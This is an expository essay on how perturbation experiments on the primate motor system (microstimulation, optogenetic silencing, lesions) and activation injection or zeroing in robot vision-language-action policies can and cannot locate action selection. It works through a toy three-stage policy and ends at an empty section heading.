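# What stimulating and silencing the motor system teaches about locating action selection in neural policies

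## Background: how brains and robot policies are disturbed to learn how they work

Perturbation experiments are one of the oldest ways to find out what the parts of a controller do. A researcher changes the activity of one part and infers what it does from how the action changes. Neuroscientists have used this method on the motor system since 1870, with electric current, surgery, drugs and, more recently, light. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, now do much the same to neural policies. A neural policy is a trained network that turns observations, and sometimes instructions, into actions. The policies discussed here control robot arms.

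Researchers often disturb a brain or robot policy to locate action selection, the step at which the system settles on one of several available actions. When a monkey faces two targets, or a robot arm faces two blocks, something in the controller has to select which one the hand goes to. Specifying the movement (how far, how fast, along what path) and executing it with muscles or motors are separate from this selection. If disturbing one part of the controller makes the hand go to the other target, a researcher would like to conclude that this part does the selecting.

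Neural activity that accompanies a choice may be a cause of it, a consequence of it, or neither, and recording alone can't show which. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, argue that perturbation has an advantage because it randomises. The experimenter sets one variable independently of all the others, so whatever then varies with it must depend on it. This supports causal conclusions only about the variable that was randomised. Suppose a researcher uses light to randomise the firing of neurons that run from area A to area B, and both area B's activity and the animal's behaviour change. The researcher can conclude that the neurons from A influence both, but the link between B's activity and the behaviour is still only a correlation, since the light may have changed the behaviour through a route other than B.

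A part can also matter to an action without helping to determine which action it is. A part has an instructive role if it supplies information that determines the action, and a permissive role if it supplies only the conditions that other parts need to work. Cutting a robot's power cable stops the arm from picking up any block, but the cable's role is permissive because it carries no information about which block to pick.

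### The motor system

The primary motor cortex (M1) is a strip of the brain's surface near the top of the head, just in front of the groove that separates the frontal and parietal lobes. Fritsch and Hitzig discovered motor cortex by looking for the area where electric current made an animal move, according to *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*. In front of M1 lie the premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area, which researchers associate with forming an intention to act and sequencing complex movements. These areas send signals to M1, and some receive signals back, according to *Imaging of Motor Cortex Physiology in Parkinson's Disease*. M1 also receives the output of the cerebellum and of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The thalamus relays the signals from the basal ganglia.

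Axons from both M1 and premotor cortex descend to the spinal cord. Most act on the muscles through intermediate spinal neurons, though in primates some contact the motor neurons directly. *Corticotectal Projections From the Premotor or Primary Motor Cortex* also describes routes through several brainstem structures, including the superior colliculus, which receives denser input from the premotor areas than from M1. Premotor cortex, a planning area, can therefore influence the muscles without going through M1. According to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*, planning areas in the human brain may also influence the spinal cord independently of M1.

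### What current, light, drugs and lesions do to brain tissue

In intracortical microstimulation (ICMS), an experimenter passes small currents through an electrode in the cortex to make neurons fire. The currents range from a few microamperes (µA, millionths of an ampere) to about a hundred. The pulses are very short, and experimenters often deliver them in trains. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* mapped the hand area of M1 in monkeys using trains of 13 pulses, each 0.2 milliseconds long, at 350 pulses per second. Each train lasted about 35 milliseconds and was enough to move a finger, a wrist or a forearm.

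A simple rule estimates how far from the tip a pulse excites neurons directly:

$$r = \sqrt{I/K}$$

Here *I* is the current and *K* is a constant for how excitable the tissue is. *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* uses an average *K* of 1,292 µA per square millimetre, which gives a radius of 124 micrometres at 20 µA and 249 micrometres at 80 µA. Quadrupling the current doubles the radius, which makes the excited volume eight times as large. The value of *K* is not very certain, though. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate of 400 micrometres for a 40 µA pulse, more than twice the radius that the average *K* gives.

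The current also sets off spikes in axons that pass the electrode tip. These spikes travel forwards to the axon's targets and backwards to its cell body, which may be some distance away. The targets may then fire too, especially during fast trains of pulses, when each input arrives before the effect of the last has faded. In the monkey recordings of *Mapping Horizontal Spread*, activity spread no further than 3 to 4 millimetres, about the length of the local axon branches. Raising the current from 20 to 80 µA strengthened the activity at responding sites, but many distant sites still did not respond.

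In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues implanted arrays of 96 electrodes in the M1 of three macaques and gave single pulses of 5 to 50 µA while the animals sat calmly without a task. Neurons throughout the array fired within 12 milliseconds, then typically stopped firing for up to 150 milliseconds. Neurons less than a millimetre from the electrode were more likely to fire than distant ones, but the silence lasted about as long at every distance. The excitation and the silence both grew steeply with current. A change of 10 to 20 µA took a neuron from 5% to 95% of its maximum response. A second pulse during the silence evoked spikes as usual and restarted the silence.

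Electric current excites whatever lies near an electrode's tip, whereas optogenetics lets experimenters excite or silence chosen neurons. They give those neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein that originally comes from microbes, then control them with light. *Light Up the Brain* (Lee, Lavoie and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual proteins. Channelrhodopsin-2 is a channel that opens under blue light and lets positive ions into the cell, which makes it fire. Halorhodopsin and archaerhodopsin are pumps that work under yellow light and hold the cell below its firing threshold. Genetic methods restrict the protein to one type of cell, or to the cells of one area. An experimenter can therefore excite only the axons arriving from, say, the opposite hemisphere, even where they are tangled up with others that an electrode would also excite.

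Stimulating chosen cells also affects other cells. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2023), in *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation*, shone blue light for 2, 5 or 10 milliseconds on the touch cortex of anaesthetised rats and imaged the response with a dye that tracks membrane voltage. Activity spread a few millimetres from the light, and longer pulses produced larger and wider responses. Eight weeks after the gene transfer, the response was stronger, decayed more slowly, and looked more like the response to ICMS than it did after three or four weeks.

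An experimenter can use light to silence excitatory neurons either directly, through proteins that suppress their firing, or indirectly, by exciting the inhibitory neurons that shut them down. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight methods in awake mice. Exciting the inhibitory neurons removed more than 80% of the excitatory neurons' spikes near the beam, even with quite weak light. But the silencing spread much further than the light. It had a resolution of about a millimetre, whereas blue light fell to half its intensity 135 micrometres to the side of the beam. The silencing spreads because cortical neurons excite one another, so when one patch goes quiet, its neighbours lose input and fire less too. A change that a disturbance causes outside the part under test is called an off-target effect.

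The timing of silencing is also imprecise. With the indirect method, silencing became detectable about 4 milliseconds after the light came on and was strongest at about 18 milliseconds. It arrived about 10 milliseconds later at a distance of 2 millimetres. When the light went off, the neurons fired above their normal rate, by about 10% after half a second of light and by more than 30% after four seconds, even with weak light. This rebound took hundreds of milliseconds to fade. Such rebounds are part of a system's recovery dynamics, the way its internal state and behaviour return, or fail to return, to normal after a disturbance.

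Drugs act more slowly, over minutes to hours. The usual one is muscimol, which activates the receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter and so stops nearby neurons from firing. In *The cerebellum linearly encodes whisker position during voluntary movement*, an injection into the whisker area of motor cortex abolished activity there within 10 minutes and could act for up to three hours, which was too long to record the same cerebellar neurons before and after. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* reports a typical spread of less than 2 millimetres and a return to normal within two days, with injections at most once a week. Cooling a patch of cortex can also silence it. Neuroscientists call all such temporary silencing inactivation.

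A lesion, whether made by an experimenter or caused by a stroke, permanently destroys neurons and their connections. As Li and colleagues note, much of neuroscientists' knowledge of what each cortical area does comes from lesions, drugs and cooling, which all act on regions larger than a cubic millimetre. These methods are coarse in a mouse, whose brain is about 10 millimetres long.

### How a vision-language-action model produces a movement

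A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural policy that outputs robot actions and is built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) disturbed the activations of five VLAs and of ACT, a small policy that takes no language input. Their main example is π0.5, a VLA with about three billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence.

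π0.5 takes in camera images and a written instruction such as "put the soup in the basket". Its first stage cuts the images into patches and the text into word fragments, and turns each piece into a token, which is a long vector of numbers. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In simplified form, for layer ℓ:

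$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The layer's contribution *f* has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at its own position. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, the vector that leaves layer 10 still contains the sum of the earlier layers' contributions, which affects what it means to "remove" a layer.

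In π0.5, a separate module called the action expert turns the vision-language model's activations into motor commands. The expert has 18 layers, each of which draws on the vision-language tokens. It also has 50 token positions of its own, which hold the next 50 actions, together called an action chunk. Each action is seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. The expert produces the chunk by flow matching, starting from random numbers and turning them into usable actions over ten small corrections.

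Other VLAs are built differently, and only some have a separate action expert that an experimenter could disturb. SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, has one whose layers alternate between attending to the vision-language model and attending only to the action tokens. GR00T N1.5 has three modules in sequence and produces 16 actions at a time. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate expert. A single language model of seven billion parameters processes everything, and a small output network turns the result into eight actions. X-VLA also generates its actions in a single transformer.

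All of these policies run in a closed loop. The policy computes a chunk of actions, the robot carries out some or all of it, and the policy computes the next chunk from new camera images. Altering one action therefore alters the next observation and every action that follows. The same is true of brains. When a disturbance leaves an arm in an unusual position, the behaviour that follows is partly a response to the disturbance and partly an ordinary response to the arm's new position.

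### Replacing a policy's activations

Activation patching replaces an activation in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, with its value from another. Interpretability researchers developed it on language models. They run the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's answer changes.

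A robot task takes many forward passes, so patching a single one may do very little. Activation injection repeats the patching at every step of an episode, with activations recorded in a donor episode. In the six-policy injection study, the experimenters first recorded a successful donor episode A. They then started a recipient episode B and at every step *t* applied the rule

$$\mathbf{H}^{B,(\ell)}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{H}^{A,(\ell)}_t, \qquad \ell \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$$

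**H** stands for the residual-stream vectors at layer ℓ, and the set on the right contains the layers chosen for injection, from one layer to all of them. The rest of the forward pass runs as usual on the replaced values. When the two episodes' token sequences differed in length, the experimenters overwrote only the 50 action positions, not the image and text tokens. When B outlasted A, the injection stopped and the policy continued without it. This happened in fewer than 5% of the episodes that crossed two tasks.

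The donor and recipient can differ in their instructions alone or in their scenes as well. In null injection, the donor ran with the correct instruction and the recipient gets none. In same-scene injection, both face the same objects under different instructions. In cross-task injection, the scenes differ too, so the recipient's cameras show one task while its injected activations come from another. The main cross-task experiments on π0.5 overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from zero) at all 50 action positions, which left very little computation between the injected values and the motor commands. In these experiments, the arm nearly always followed the donor.

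"Followed" needs a measure, and the usual one is the override rate, the share of injected steps or episodes in which behaviour resembles the donor task more than the current one. The study compares directions of movement by their cosine, which is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a^{\text{inj}}_t, a^{A}_t) - \cos(a^{\text{inj}}_t, a^{B}_t)$$

The first term compares the injected policy's action with the donor's action, and the second compares it with the recipient task's action. A positive difference counts for the donor. The main rate excludes near-ties, where the difference is 0.05 or less in either direction. This removes 0.3% of steps on π0.5 but 60% on X-VLA, so the study also reports a rate that includes every step.

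Two cruder interventions will come up often. An experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream, scaled to vary the strength of the push, or set activations to zero. Zeroing a layer's full output also removes the sum of all earlier layers' contributions at the zeroed positions, whereas zeroing only what the layer adds leaves the rest of the stream intact. In the six-policy injection study, zeroing applied to the full output in most models, but for software reasons it applied only to the MLP's contribution in SmolVLA. It was therefore a much milder intervention in SmolVLA than in X-VLA.

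### Pairing the methods

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both need to explain how distributed mechanisms give rise to complex behaviour, and that interpretability researchers can learn from the methods and mistakes of neuroscience. This is easier if disturbances to brains and networks are described in the same terms. At any moment, the state of a brain area is a list of firing rates, and the state of a network layer is a list of activations. Either list is a point in a space with one axis per neuron or unit. The states that the system reaches without intervention make up its natural state distribution, which usually occupies a small part of that space. A disturbance can move the state within this region or push it outside.

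A null dimension is a direction in which neural activity can change without changing the output under study. For example, suppose two neurons drive a muscle and only the sum of their firing rates matters. Raising one rate by five spikes per second and lowering the other by five leaves the force unchanged, so changing the two rates by equal and opposite amounts is a null dimension.

Most methods for disturbing the brain have a similar-looking operation on a model. Patterned stimulation, the most recent of these methods, is the counterpart of injection into a model. Experimenters aim light at individually chosen neurons. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* reviews one experiment in which the beam traced spirals 16 micrometres wide over selected cells in a mouse's visual cortex, in ten 10-millisecond pulses spread over half a second.

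The paired methods all differ in roughly the same ways. An experimenter can record every activation in a model, but nobody can do the same in an animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that no method has yet recorded more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once, at single-spike resolution, in any organism. In a model, the experimenter can also disturb exactly the intended target and rerun the same trial with and without the disturbance. Flow matching starts from random numbers, so two runs match only if the experimenter fixes those as well. The six-policy injection study reused the donor's random numbers on the physical robot but not in simulation.

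| Brain method | Model counterpart | What they share | Where the pairing breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMS | Adding a vector to the residual stream | Both add activity from outside to whatever is already there | Current also fires passing axons and sets off a long inhibition. The model experimenter chooses every number in the vector and can record all its effects. |
| Silencing with light, drugs or cold | Setting activations to zero | Both take away a part's output for a time | Silencing spreads to neighbouring tissue, and a rebound can follow. Zeroing hits exactly the chosen values and stops on command, but an all-zero vector may never occur naturally in the model. |
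| Lesion | Removing a component | Both eliminate the part | Surviving tissue can adapt, and the loss is permanent. A model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, and the experimenter can put the component back and rerun the same trial. |
| Patterned stimulation | Activation injection | Both impose a chosen pattern | Light drives a selection of cells while most of the brain goes unrecorded. Injection sets every value at the chosen layer and positions to a recorded number, at every step. |

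## Stating what the disturbance is supposed to show

When experimenters overwrote the last two layers of π0.5's action expert, the arm nearly always followed the donor. The claim that action selection happens in those layers can mean at least six different things, and the result fits most of them. Researchers therefore have to say which meaning they are testing before they choose a disturbance.

Suppose P is part of the controller of a robot arm facing two blocks, or a brain area in a monkey facing two targets.

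| Claim about P | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The system cannot choose correctly without P. | An experimenter silences P, and the arm still goes to the right block as often as before. |
| Sufficient | Setting P's activity fixes which block the arm goes to. | An experimenter gives P the activity that goes with the other block, and the arm keeps to its original block, or switches only in some scenes. |
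| Instructive | P supplies information that determines the choice. | Changing P's pattern of activity, without changing its overall level, never changes the choice. |
| Permissive | P supplies only the conditions that other parts need. | Changing P's pattern, at the same overall level, sends the arm to the other block. |
| Relay | P passes on a choice that an earlier part has made. | P settles on one block while its inputs still carry a mixture of both. |
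| Site of competition | The alternatives compete in P until one wins. | P passes a mixture on as a mixture, or its inputs already carry only one alternative. |

Several of these claims can be true of the same part. A relay, for example, is instructive because later parts may get the choice only from it, and it will often pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency too. But people who say that a part selects the action usually mean that the alternatives compete there, which a high override rate can't establish.

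### Necessary and sufficient

*Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) gives the usual laboratory tests of necessity and sufficiency. A part is necessary for a behaviour if it is active when the behaviour occurs and silencing it abolishes the behaviour. It is sufficient if activating it evokes the behaviour. In a neural policy, zeroing a layer tests necessity, and injecting donor activations tests sufficiency.

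Parker uses very small circuits to show how both tests can mislead. If a neuron x₁ excites an output neuron y, activating x₁ makes y fire and silencing x₁ stops it, so x₁ passes both tests. If the circuit also has a neuron x₂ that can take over when x₁ goes quiet, silencing x₁ no longer stops y. Then x₁ fails the test of necessity, even if it does the same job in the undisturbed circuit as before.

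The test of sufficiency can fail in the other direction. Suppose x₁ also excites x₂, x₃ and x₄, and y fires only when the inputs from all four add up. Activating x₁ still makes y fire. An experimenter who records only x₁ and y will call x₁ sufficient, although its input alone is too weak to make y fire.

Feedback makes the effects of a disturbance even harder to interpret. Parker simulated a circuit in which x₂ inhibits the output neuron y₁, while y₁ excites x₁, which drives the whole circuit. Removing x₂ raised y₁'s activity, as expected, but strengthening x₂ made y₁ oscillate instead of reducing its activity. In another version, x₂ also inhibits a second output neuron, which itself inhibits y₁. Without x₂, both output neurons are less inhibited, and the two effects on y₁ can cancel, so the experimenter may conclude that x₂ has no influence.

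Claims of sufficiency are also a problem outside small circuits. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited* points out that a complex behaviour needs a large set of circumstances, which are sufficient only together. Neuroscientists almost never know all of them. They also tend to call a group of neurons sufficient based on one experiment, without measuring the later processes that those neurons act on.

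Gomez-Marin, in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, objects to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". He argues that neuroscientists set out to understand behaviour but settle for establishing counterfactual dependencies, such as that the animal would not have moved had this circuit been silent. Such a dependency is real but does not yet explain the behaviour. Gomez-Marin quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel on Mrs Smith, who turns a switch and lights a room. Turning the switch is not sufficient, since many other conditions must also hold, and it is not absolutely necessary, since an event can have more than one set of sufficient conditions. People call the switch the cause because they have picked it out from a long list of conditions and taken the rest for granted.

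The phrase is harmless as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a part and one that activates it. But the researcher still has to argue for any claim about what the part does, because both a switch and the person who decides to turn it would pass the two tests.

### Instructive and permissive

The distinction between instructive and permissive roles bears more directly on what makes the decision. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, borrowed it from genetics after they found that temporarily silencing two brain areas ruined learned skills that survived permanent lesions of the same areas. By their strict standard, an instructive circuit must contribute essential information or computation "not otherwise available to the system implementing the behaviour". A permissive circuit contributes no such information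 or computation, even if the behaviour acutely requires its activity.

Wolff and Ölveczky, two members of that team, later reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments more broadly. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018), they warn that the results can be hard to interpret when functions are distributed over large networks. Silencing part of such a network is, on its own, a poor guide to that part's role, because the behaviour may stop whether the part was selecting the action or only keeping the parts around it working.

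A better test is to change the pattern of a part's activity and see whether the action changes to match. *Permissive and instructive causality* compares an instructive cause to a billiard ball, whose speed and angle determine how the next ball moves.

Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment by Znamenskiy and Zador that shows the difference. Rats had to discriminate between sounds, and disturbing their auditory cortex unselectively made them worse at the task. Disturbing only the neurons that run from auditory cortex to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, biased the rats' decisions in a direction that depended on the sound frequencies to which the stimulated neurons were tuned. The general loss of performance fits either role, but a bias that depends on what the neurons encode is much better evidence that they instruct the choice.

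In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two roles in three stages, using only silencing. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and silenced the primary visual cortex (V1) with light.

1. They silenced V1 briefly on a third of the trials. The mice became much worse at detecting the patterns on those trials.
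2. They kept the light on for entire sessions of about an hour, six days running. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered, although V1 was still quiet.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned within a day.

The third stage is informative because brief silencing still impaired the mice after they had recovered. If V1 had only been keeping some other area excitable, and the mice had recovered because that area adjusted to V1's absence, brief silencing should then have done little harm. The adjustment doesn't seem to have worn off overnight, when V1 was active again, because the mice didn't start each day of continuous silencing badly. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and that the mice switch to other circuits when they have to.

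This is decent evidence that mice normally use V1 for the task, but it doesn't fit well with Otchy and colleagues' definition. If mice can detect the patterns with V1 silenced, the information was available elsewhere, so V1's contribution was not strictly essential. (The light removed only about three quarters of V1's firing, but mice with V1 lesions also recovered substantially.) Quintana and colleagues avoid this problem by calling V1 the "default" circuit. Anyone who calls a part instructive should therefore specify whether that part is the only possible source of the information or just the usual one.

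The three-stage test is of little use for a neural policy with fixed weights. Nothing in such a policy slowly adjusts its excitability, so zeroing a layer for longer mostly repeats the same experiment. Injecting activity from another episode is more useful because it changes the content of a layer's activity, not just the amount. If a part is purely permissive, its activity should be much the same in the donor and recipient episodes, so replacing the recipient's activity with the donor's should not change the choice.

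### What a randomised disturbance leaves open

Some instructive parts are relays, and overwriting a part can't show whether it is one. Jazayeri and Afraz explain why with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. When an experimenter randomises a variable, its incoming arrows no longer count, because the experimenter now sets its value. Its outgoing arrows remain. The experiment can therefore reveal what the variable influences, but not what normally determines it. Whether P made a choice or received it from an earlier part depends on P's incoming arrows, which overwriting P removes.

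A disturbance can also change behaviour by a route other than the one under study, and even a direct effect doesn't necessarily show what the disturbed part is for. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate this with an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is the transistor's function to reduce noise? It may be, but the added noise doesn't show it. In the brain, even the claim that a part influences behaviour is a matter of degree, because an experimenter can't set a firing rate directly, only alter it indirectly with light or current.

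The philosopher Caitlin Mace reaches a similar conclusion from the practice of neuroscience in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (2025). Mace considers an experimenter who disturbs a middle part of a chain and measures behaviour at the end. To work out what that part does, the experimenter must already know what the earlier parts did to its input and what the later parts did to its output. Neuroscientists can't yet hold all those other parts fixed.

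Mace's example is the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Experimenters gave mice foot shocks in one place while reactivating dentate gyrus cells that had been active when the mice explored another. The mice later froze in that other place, where they had never been shocked. The experimenters concluded that the cells store memories. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells could hold the whole memory, part of it, or an index to a memory stored elsewhere. They could also keep similar memories apart, complete a partial memory, or modulate another structure that does one of these things.

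Mace recommends picking a few candidate functions and designing experiments that tell them apart. Bernier and colleagues (2017) did this by inhibiting the dentate gyrus at different times. Inhibition during training impaired learning, but inhibition during later recall in the training context did not stop the mice from remembering. Inhibition in a similar but harmless context made mice that had not seen that context before freeze more than controls. This suggests that the dentate gyrus helps tell contexts apart, a role the original experiment could not have distinguished from storage. The candidates come from earlier research, so experimenters can only choose among functions that somebody has already thought of.

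Researchers who study neural policies can hold the other layers at recorded values while they change one, a control that neuroscientists lack. They still need to name the candidate functions first.

### Bringing the argument to interpretability

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this case to interpretability researchers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Ablation, patching and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) can all establish relevance, but the same effect may be consistent with several roles.

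Their main biological example is the songbird work by Otchy and colleagues. They cite it with Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), a paper on attributing functions to brain structures from the behavioural effects of lesions, to support the point that an acute intervention can disrupt downstream circuits instead of isolating a local function. They draw a parallel with language models, where later components partly compensate when experimenters ablate an attention head, one of the units that carry out a layer's attention. The amount of compensation varies with the input. The measured effect therefore depends on how the rest of the network responds as well as on what the head does.

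The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is a set of five principles for researchers to apply repeatedly, on top of a general warning that results depend on how one measures. Researchers should:

- treat the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits or whole populations) as a hypothesis;
- distinguish information that they can decode from a component from information that the network uses;
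- distinguish causal relevance from causal role;
- work out how the components' roles depend on one another;
- check which parts of the explanation survive in other conditions and in other networks, and revise the choice of what to study if necessary.

The example for the fourth principle comes from mouse premotor cortex, where experimenters silenced one hemisphere or both while the mouse planned a movement. Planning activity recovered quickly when they silenced one hemisphere but not when they silenced both. Together, these results suggest that each hemisphere can restore the other's activity, which neither experiment would have shown on its own.

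The third principle matters most for locating action selection. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predict where and when a disturbance should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay much the same. The advice is sound, but the paper reports no new experiments and does not derive these predictions for any particular operation. For selection, one can derive them by hand.

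### A toy policy

In an invented example, a three-stage policy moves an arm along a ruler with one block at 10 cm and another at 30 cm.

- **Evidence.** Two numbers, *e*₁₀ and *e*₃₀, measure how strongly the scene and instruction favour each block.
- **Selector.** Two units take in the evidence and compete. The larger goes to 1 and the smaller to 0. Call the results *s*₁₀ and *s*₃₀.
- **Relay.** One number holds the target coordinate in centimetres, and the arm goes there:

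$$x = 10\,s_{10} + 30\,s_{30}$$

In the recipient episode the evidence is (0.7, 0.3), so the selector settles on (1, 0) and the arm goes to 10 cm. In the donor episode the evidence is (0.2, 0.8), the selector settles on (0, 1), and the arm goes to 30 cm.

Now overwrite one stage of the recipient with the donor's values. With the donor's evidence, the 30 cm unit wins and the arm goes to 30 cm. With the donor's selector activity, the relay receives (0, 1) and the arm goes to 30 cm. With the donor's relay value, the arm goes to 30 cm regardless of what the selector has chosen. **The override rate is 100% at all three stages, but the alternatives compete at only one of them.**

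Zeroing doesn't distinguish the stages either. Setting the relay value or the selector's output to 0 sends the arm to 0 cm, where there is no block. Zeroing the evidence leaves the selector with a tie it can't break. Each stage therefore looks both necessary and sufficient.

Injection at least reveals a permissive part. Suppose the arm also needs a power signal that equals 1 in every episode. Zeroing the signal stops the arm, but replacing the recipient's 1 with the donor's 1 changes nothing, so the signal's override rate is 0%.

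**Mixing the two targets.** Instead of overwriting a stage completely, replace its value with a blend, where α is the donor's share. At the relay, the target becomes

$$x = (1-\alpha)\cdot 10 + \alpha\cdot 30 = 10 + 20\alpha$$

A half-strength mix (α = 0.5) sends the arm to 20 cm, between the blocks, where there is nothing to pick up. Blending the units' activities at the selector, before they compete, instead gives a half-strength mix of (0.45, 0.55), so the 30 cm unit wins and the arm goes to 30 cm. As α rises from 0 to 1, the arm goes to 10 cm until α reaches 0.4, then jumps to 30 cm, and never goes to 20 cm. If the donor's evidence were weaker, say (0.4, 0.6), the half-strength mix would be (0.55, 0.45) and the arm would go to 10 cm.

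Blending the evidence gives the same jump, because the selector still comes afterwards. So an all-or-none response shows that the competition takes place at the injected stage or later, while an intermediate response suggests that it took place earlier. The exact point of injection also matters. If the experimenter blends the selector's outputs after the competition, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5) and the arm goes to 20 cm, as it does with the relay.

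Averages and override rates can both hide whether a disturbance switches the arm between two movements or produces one in between. If noise sends the arm to 10 cm on half of the trials and to 30 cm on the other half, the mean is 20 cm, just as it would be if every trial ended at 20 cm, so the experimenter has to look at single trials. On a real arm, a movement halfway between two directions resembles both about equally. The main override rate in the six-policy injection study leaves out such near-ties, which are the movements that would point to a relay.

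**Releasing the injection midway.** Now give the selector a memory. At each step, each unit adds its previous result to the new evidence before competing:

$$v_i(t) = e_i(t) + s_i(t-1)$$

At the first step there is no previous result, so the evidence alone determines the action. At each later step, the previous step's winner starts with an advantage of 1. One test is to inject the donor's values starting at the first step and stop halfway through the episode.

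If the injection was at the relay, the selector's choice was 10 cm throughout. The relay receives that choice as soon as the injection ends, and the arm turns back. If the injection was at the selector, the units compete with values of 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 for the 10 cm block and 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 for the 30 cm block, so the arm carries on to 30 cm even though the evidence now favours the 10 cm block.

An injection at the evidence stage also leaves the arm heading for 30 cm, because it has changed what the selector holds. To tell the two stages apart, the experimenter can reverse the timing and start the injection halfway through. By then the selector holds 10 cm, which adds 1 to that target's score. With the donor's evidence, 10 cm scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and 30 cm scores 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, so the arm keeps to its original block. Overwriting the selector at that point still redirects the arm.

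| Disturbance | Evidence | Selector | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overwriting throughout | 30 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Half-strength mix | 30 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm |
| Full overwriting, released halfway | stays with 30 cm | stays with 30 cm | returns to 10 cm |
| Full overwriting, started halfway | stays with 10 cm | switches to 30 cm | switches to 30 cm |

The timing tests work only because this selector holds its state. Without that memory, the arm would turn back to 10 cm whenever the injection stopped, whichever stage the experimenter had overwritten. π0.5 computes each action chunk from new camera images, so a choice may persist mainly through the position of the arm. If the hand is already next to the 30 cm block when the injection stops, π0.5 may keep selecting that block from the new images, even though no layer has stored the choice.

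## Forcing a whole movement: long stimulation trains and replayed activations

Fully overwriting any stage of the toy policy sent the arm to the donor's block, whether or not the alternatives competed at that stage. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on real controllers. Half a second of current at one spot in a monkey's motor cortex can bring its hand to its mouth. Replaying activations recorded during one task can make π0.5 repeat that task's movements, even when its camera images and instruction come from another.

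### Half a second of current

Most earlier experimenters had stimulated motor cortex for less than 50 milliseconds at a time. This produces muscle twitches, which were enough to show which part of the body each site affected. Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, instead used trains of 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey's reach and the burst of motor cortex firing that accompanies it. They tested 324 sites in the M1 and premotor cortex of two monkeys, mostly at 200 pulses per second and 25 to 150 µA.

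Stimulating one site made the hand on the opposite side of the body close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial and began within 33 milliseconds. The hand's direction depended on where it started, but it always ended at or near the mouth. It usually stayed there until the end of a one-second current, while a 100-millisecond current cut the movement short. The team found 12 neighbouring sites of this kind in one monkey and 10 in the other, and the hand never arrived facing away from the mouth.

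At 279 of the 324 sites (86%), stimulation moved some part of the body to a repeatable final posture. Stimulating one site partly opened a closed jaw and partly closed a wide-open one. At another site, where the final posture had the elbow half bent, the team recorded muscle activity while holding the arm still. Which muscle the current activated depended on the elbow's angle. It activated the biceps, which bends the elbow, when the elbow was straight, and the triceps, which straightens it, when the elbow was fully bent.

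The postures formed a rough map. The evoked hand position went from high to low along one direction across the cortex, and from one side of the body to the other along a roughly perpendicular direction. Stimulating M1 mainly brought the hand into the space in front of the chest, where monkeys handle objects. In one cluster of sites, neurons responded both to touch on part of the body and to the sight of objects near it. Stimulating these sites produced movements that looked like self-defence. At a site where neurons responded to touch on the left temple and to objects near it, stimulation made the left eye close, the head turn away and the left arm shoot up with the palm outwards.

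Graziano and colleagues thought the current had probably produced a movement command, and not a sensation that made the monkey flinch. The movement began very quickly, and the same movements occurred under anaesthesia. Afterwards the monkeys went straight back to resting or eating, whereas real threats left them agitated.

They concluded that M1 and premotor cortex form a single map of postures in the space around the body. In a later review, Graziano (2006) suggested that subregions of motor cortex may emphasise different categories of useful behaviour. The original paper was more cautious, noting that stimulation is unnatural, that each site may influence a range of movements, and that the current might evoke only the most strongly represented one.

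The stimulation also interrupted what the monkeys were doing. A monkey reaching for fruit abandoned the reach, went to the evoked posture, and reached for the fruit again when the current stopped. If it already had the fruit in its hand, it went to the posture first and ate afterwards. When an obstacle stood in the way, the hand pressed against it until the current ended rather than going around it.

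### What the current replaces

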